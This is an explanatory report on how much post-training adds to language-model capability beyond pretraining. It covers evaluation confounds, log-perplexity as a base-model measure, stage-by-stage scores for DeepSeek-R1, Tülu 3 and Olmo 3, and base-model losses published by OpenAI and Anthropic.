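Some of the apparent gain from post-training comes from testing the base model badly. Researchers often wrap the question in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Base Qwen models score much worse with the official template than without it. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely raised its score to what the base model had scored without the template.

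The program that grades the answers can cause a similar error. In *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a base Qwen model ends its solution to a science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, it gives the same answer but puts the letter B in a box, as maths training teaches it to. A grading program that checks only the box marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

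Lyu generated answers from released pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on maths, and scored them in two ways. One used answer-reading programs copied from public code, and the other used a program that accepts a clearly stated answer wherever it appears. For four pairs with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside maths was 22.5 points with the public programs, but 4.0 points with the more tolerant program on the same text. Lyu concluded that 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. The estimate was 77% when language models read the answers independently, and 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

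The problem doesn't always occur. On free-form maths problems, both models nearly always used the box, and the two programs agreed where the public one looked only in the box. A 32-billion-parameter pair showed almost no format gain, because its base model used the box when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests their makers had not used them for, so the 82% does not correct anyone's published figure. But the choice of program clearly matters, because on identical answers the largest and smallest gains measured by the public programs typically differed by 15 points.

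Published baselines may have the same fault. In an essay cited by Lyu, Chandak and colleagues compared the base-model scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning with official scores for the same models, and argued that part of the reported improvement came from low baselines. Sampling settings matter too, as Karan and Du's low-temperature runs showed.

### Mid-training

Mid-training blurs the boundary between pretraining and post-training. A developer might add worked solutions to the last tenth of pretraining or use the same solutions for SFT afterwards. The final model could be much the same, but researchers would attribute the gains from those solutions to the base model in the first case and to post-training in the second.

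Pretraining also changes what later training can achieve. Qu describes experiments from 2025 in which Zhang and colleagues controlled pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together, on artificial reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning helped most on tasks near the edge of what the model could already do. Moving part of a fixed compute budget into mid-training could make the model generalise substantially better after reinforcement learning. Qu also cites work by Gandhi and colleagues, who took a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning and continued its pretraining on text with many examples of habits such as checking and backtracking. The model then improved under reinforcement learning.

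If reinforcement learning adds 5 points without mid-training and 20 with it, the extra 15 can't be credited to either stage alone, as in the worked example. Researchers can avoid having to divide the credit by treating mid-training as a separate factor. To do this, they apply the same reinforcement learning to a copy of the model from before mid-training and one from after it. Bansal and colleagues could do this because they had pretrained their own model. For most commercial models, outsiders don't even learn whether there was a mid-training stage.

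### Thinking time

Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to write much longer solutions, and longer solutions tend to be more accurate. The improvement then comes partly from training and partly from the extra computation used for each answer.

Whether to count the extra computing as part of the effect of post-training depends on the purpose. A user who pays for the answers wants to know how the models compare at the same cost. Someone studying what training did may want to let each model write without a length limit, because using a long solution well is one of the skills it learned in training.

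To compare the models at an equal number of tokens, researchers can sample several answers from the base model and take the most common one. This method can help the base model far more than the tuned one, as it did in the tests by Karouzos and colleagues. Cutting off the tuned model at the base model's usual length is less fair, because the tuned model may not have reached an answer by then. The most informative result is a plot of each model's accuracy against the number of tokens used.

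### What log-perplexity measures

All these confounds affect benchmark scores, so log-perplexity is a useful measure of the base model because it needs no answers, formats or prompts. It is the pretraining loss measured on text kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A program gives the model the beginning of a text, such as "I really like", and looks up the probability the model assigns to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". The program takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, repeats this for every token and averages the results. A probability of 20% gives 1.61 and 40% gives 0.92, so lower is better.

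Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and adds that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That independence is its main advantage for attribution, because it can show whether two products rest on equally good base models even if their developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

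Log-perplexity can't measure what post-training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o3 also reasons at length before it answers. The similar losses rule out a better base model as the main cause, but they don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the longer reasoning.

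Comparing models from different developers is harder because model families divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose one model splits a page into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.25. The total loss is 100 for both, so they predict the page equally well, although the second appears worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this. The choice of text remains a problem because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and a model can improve at predicting code without improving equally at everything else.

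An average over tokens can also obscure large changes in the few tokens that determine whether post-training will work. Imagine a 1,000-token proof with one difficult step, to which the base model gives a 1% chance. Raising that to 50% makes the whole proof 50 times as likely, which could be enough for reinforcement learning to find it, but lowers the average loss on the proof by only 0.004. Qu cites theoretical work that also concludes that loss alone doesn't capture how the probability a base model gives to good answers affects later training. Pass@k with many attempts measures that probability more directly.

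### What developers need to disclose

Few developers publish enough for anyone to check their explanation of an improvement. Even the amount of computing behind a reasoning model is hard to judge from its scores, as Epoch AI points out, partly because SFT can do much of the work. A claim that post-training caused a gain is believable only if the developer discloses at least the following:

- The exact base model, with its parameters, training tokens and compute. If the old and new products have different bases, the developer also needs to publish the score of the new recipe on the old base or of the old recipe on the new one.
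- Any mid-training, with a description of the data and scores from before and after it. Instruction data and exam-style questions in pretraining belong here too.
- Every stage of post-training, including its compute and any other models that wrote or judged the answers.
- The base model's score under the best prompt and sampling settings the developer could find, with one answer-reading program for both models. Publishing the raw answers lets others score them again.
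- The average number of tokens per answer, the number of attempts and any tools the model could use.
- A search for overlap between the training data and the tests. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A search of the post-training data alone would miss problems that the base model memorised earlier, so the developer should also report results on a test written after pretraining ended.
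- Results from repeated runs, and from a second base model if the claim is about the recipe in general.

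## How much post-training has added to measured capability

Published before-and-after scores seldom meet all these conditions, but there are enough of them to compare. The gains range from almost nothing to a more than fourfold rise in accuracy. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team measured. RLHF accounts for only a small part of the published gains, since most of the large ones came from other kinds of post-training.

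### RLHF in InstructGPT and GPT-4

In the first and still most striking result for RLHF, contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so pretraining the larger model took about 135 times as much compute. Judged by contractors' preferences, the tuning helped at least as much as that increase in compute.

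Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions being followed, the figure fell to 71%, so a good prompt supplied part of the benefit. Both figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which came before the reward model.

A year later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared the base model with the tuned one on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed what the base model could do.

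The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. GPT-3 often continues a request instead of answering it, and contractors will prefer almost any model that answers. OpenAI's exam prompts included solved examples, so even a base model could follow the format and pick a letter. Picking the right letter depended on knowledge and reasoning, which GPT-4 had mostly acquired in pretraining.

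The exam average also understates what RLHF did for users. OpenAI left out free-response questions because the tuned model was better at following instructions, which would have given it an unfair advantage. That is a sensible way to isolate knowledge, but following instructions is a large part of what people want from a chatbot. In the same report, OpenAI credited RLHF with a large improvement on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

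Both models also predate training that rewards long reasoning. The 0.3-point gain is good evidence about RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 and 2023, but little evidence about later post-training.

### Verifiable rewards in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known before-and-after result for RLVR in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT first. Programs checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place.

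On the AIME 2024 maths competition, accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. According to a later version of the paper, the training took about 101,000 GPU hours, roughly 4% of what the base model's pretraining took.

No RLHF result on a reasoning benchmark comes close to this 55-point rise, but a better policy for solving problems doesn't account for all of it. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, so it also used far more computation on each problem. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, had already scored 39.2%, which means a less intensive recipe had produced almost half of the rise. That recipe included tuning on some reasoning data from an earlier R1 model.

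The same paper compared two ways of training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. One was more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems. The other was SFT on about 800,000 examples that the DeepSeek team prepared with the finished R1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
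| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation produced better scores on every test and took much less computing. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the small model was learning from the results of far more pretraining than its own. Even if the gain counts as post-training, some of it depends on the teacher's scale. DeepSeek's researchers also pointed out that distillation alone can't take a student model beyond its teacher, and that going further would probably require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

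### Stage by stage in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes scores after every stage of its pipelines, which makes it possible to see where the gains after SFT come from. Its *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama 3.1 and went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Language models supplied the preference judgments, so this was not RLHF in the strict sense. These are the percentages for the 8-billion-parameter version:

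| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
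| Average of 12 tests | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

DPO added four points to the average, ten times as much as RLVR did. Almost half of that gain came from AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers. RLVR mostly raised scores on the two maths tests and instruction following, the skills it trained. Coding and safety scores ended lower than they were after SFT.

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model from the same institute, went through the same three kinds of training a year later. The 32-billion-parameter version scored as follows:

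| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

Here too, most of the later gain in maths and coding came from DPO. But the team then continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1, which scored more than five points higher on AIME 2025 and about twenty points higher on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following. The size of the gain in the last column therefore depends on how long the developer chose to train.

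Both tables begin after SFT, which was probably the largest step. Olmo had already reached 66.2% on AIME 2025 by then, mostly by imitating solutions from Qwen and DeepSeek models. The gains of a few points in the later columns therefore understate what post-training added overall, because the model had already learned its style of reasoning during SFT.

### Gains measured in pretraining compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed a wide range of improvements and estimated the increase in training compute that would raise performance on the relevant benchmark as much as each one did. This compute-equivalent gain was more than fivefold for most improvements and more than twentyfold for some. When an improvement needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

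Those figures cover more than post-training, because Davidson and colleagues also counted better prompts, tools such as a web browser, programs that let a model work in several steps, and choosing the best of many answers. Each gain comes from a task that suited the method, so multiplying the factors together wouldn't give a valid overall figure for a chatbot. The survey came before reasoning models.

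Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reasoning training techniques that appeared around September 2024 let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result.

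Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The figure still helps explain why GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better at tasks such as coding and search. On this account, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because the returns were higher there. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer, since every experiment would have been slower and more expensive.

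The compute estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run, so GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it appears that progress takes little compute. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of that pays for the experiments that make a final run efficient. A larger model may also have written some of the training data, and it is unclear whether that model's compute should count too.

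Post-training gave a high return partly because developers had been using so little compute on it. Until 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much on pretraining, so tripling post-training compute raised the total by only 2%. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would catch up with pretraining in eight months, and tripling it again would take as much compute as tripling pretraining.

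Pretraining has also become more efficient. Patel and Han measured separate factors for better data and better model recipes, which multiply to an efficiency gain of about 44 times over six years. That is larger than Epoch AI's figure for reasoning training, but the two shouldn't be ranked because they come from different kinds of models and tests. Patel and Han trained tiny models, with a budget of 10^19 operations, and tested them mainly on easy multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI's estimate is for models that solve long problems in mathematics and code.

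### Faster progress since 2024

If reasoning training adds that much capability, general measures of progress should show a change when it arrived. Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises toward infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: a maths index, the length of tasks that models can complete in tests by the evaluation group METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last combines many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On all three measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise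 found that the index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with. The measures on which progress did speed up focus on maths and programming, where programs can check answers. One would expect this pattern if RLVR caused much of the acceleration, but it also means the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

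Timing alone can't separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning, but comparing developers helps a little. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at different times, Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reasoning training may be enough to explain its speed-up, without AI agents having accelerated research.

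That reading makes post-training more important, since the same technique would explain both changes. However, figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 weaken it, because they show that the company's base models also began to improve much faster around the time of the second change.

### What the base-model losses show

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a November 2026 post that the many methods in modern AI other than pretraining are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

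To support the claim, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model doesn't lower its score by writing out its reasoning, so this measure leaves out thinking time.

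Two weeks later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with its models' losses and scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The table's figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses in one half of the table can't be compared with losses in the other.

| Model | Base-model loss | Capability index |
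|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

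OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's scale at almost the same loss, which is the clearest evidence that post-training adds to measured capability at the frontier. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 even though its base model is clearly better. Scores also rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models, with no change in loss.

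*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". On this view, a developer with a good base model can count on a certain level of ability, and further training may raise it well above that.

None of this isolates the effect of RLHF, because both GPT-4o and o3 were trained with it. The two models differ mostly in o3's reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and in the longer reasoning that this training made useful.

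Equal pretraining losses also don't quite prove that two base models are equally capable. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan warned developers could change how they end pretraining, or add a second training objective, in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. Kaplan was describing a way around a limit on loss, but the same problem arises when attributing capability gains to post-training.

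### Dividing the credit between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2

The table also contains the best evidence for Pachocki's view, because the models with the lowest losses have the highest scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 49.4 points above GPT-4o, and its base model's loss is 0.143 lower. That reduction in loss raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 40% to 47%, and makes a 1,000-token text about 10^62 times as likely.

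How many of the 49.4 points come from the better base depends on which models are compared. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the improvement in loss up to GPT-6.2 would add about 51 points, which would leave none of the gain to attribute to post-training. But in o3, post-training and thinking time had already added 22 points to a base like GPT-4o's, so at most 27 would remain for the better base.

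Both calculations are correct, but they rest on very few models. GPT-4.5's score includes the effect of its own post-training, and there is no reason to expect a given drop in loss to add the same number of points across such a wide range. OpenAI has not published a score for a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's post-training, which would show whether reasoning training adds more to a better base model.

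The rate has been unstable across Anthropic's latest models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose by 4.7 points while the loss barely fell. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 4.8 points and the loss fell more than five times as much as in the first step. The first gain looks like the result of post-training and the second at least partly the result of pretraining, but Anthropic has not published enough about either model to be sure.

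The index adds some uncertainty because Anthropic tested Claude with the best settings it had and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. This affects comparisons between the two companies' models more than comparisons among one company's models.

### The acceleration of 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR put OpenAI's figures on a timeline and fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

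The first of those lines covers a long period in which OpenAI's base models, except for GPT-4.5, hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

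OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, and the newer tokens are longer, the flat stretch would hide some real improvement. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 doesn't have this problem because both use the newer system. OpenAI also says the amount of test text is small.

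机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in the Epoch index comparable to the sevenfold acceleration in loss, though one would be expected if base models were the main source of ability. One explanation is that capability was already rising quickly before 2026, mainly because of post-training, and better pretraining then replaced that source of growth. Another is that points on the index get harder to earn as models improve. These explanations can't be distinguished using the published data.

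The flat stretch may also reflect OpenAI's own difficulties more than pretraining itself. Commenting on the METR analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. METR's two lines meet in about March 2026, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about that time in similar terms. gw treats this failure and recovery as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

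If gw is right, post-training produced nearly all the capability gains in some years partly because OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning while its pretraining was stuck. The same reinforcement learning might have achieved more on better base models. Post-training's share of past progress would then be a poor guide to its share of future progress.

Outsiders also can't tell from a chart of loss against date whether the 2026 models had better data and designs or just more training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

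### Which algorithms Anthropic means

Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the most capable available. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so fast that it accounts for most of the growth in capabilities.

This claim compares algorithms with compute and doesn't divide the algorithms by training stage, so it isn't evidence for post-training in particular. Kaplan adds that pretraining loss reflects a model's ability much better than total training compute does. That implies that a good part of the progress came from reaching a lower loss with the same compute, which is an improvement in pretraining. But the Sonnet models' scores rose at a constant loss, so another part came from something other than a lower loss.

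Kaplan also calls the whole second stage of training "reinforcement learning". In this stage, a model learns to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic's statements about how much reinforcement learning contributes therefore cover RLHF, AI feedback and verifiable rewards together. The company still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

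### Progress at a fixed loss

With enough models, we can estimate how much capability rises when the quality of the base model stays the same. Ivanov did this for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Anyone can download and test the parameters of these models, so one person can measure every base model on the same text instead of relying on the figures developers choose to publish.

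At a fixed base-model perplexity, the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data.

This is the most direct estimate available of how much recent progress has come from outside pretraining, and it suggests roughly half. That half includes more than post-training, because newer models produce longer reasoning, which raises their scores at the same perplexity. Developers also train many open models on the answers of stronger ones, so some of the gain at a fixed loss may come from another developer's larger base model, as it did when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen.

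Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The OpenAI results suggest that the share can vary widely between periods. Nearly all the improvement between GPT-4o and o3 came without a change in loss, whereas since early 2026 the company's base models have been improving faster than at any other time in the published record.
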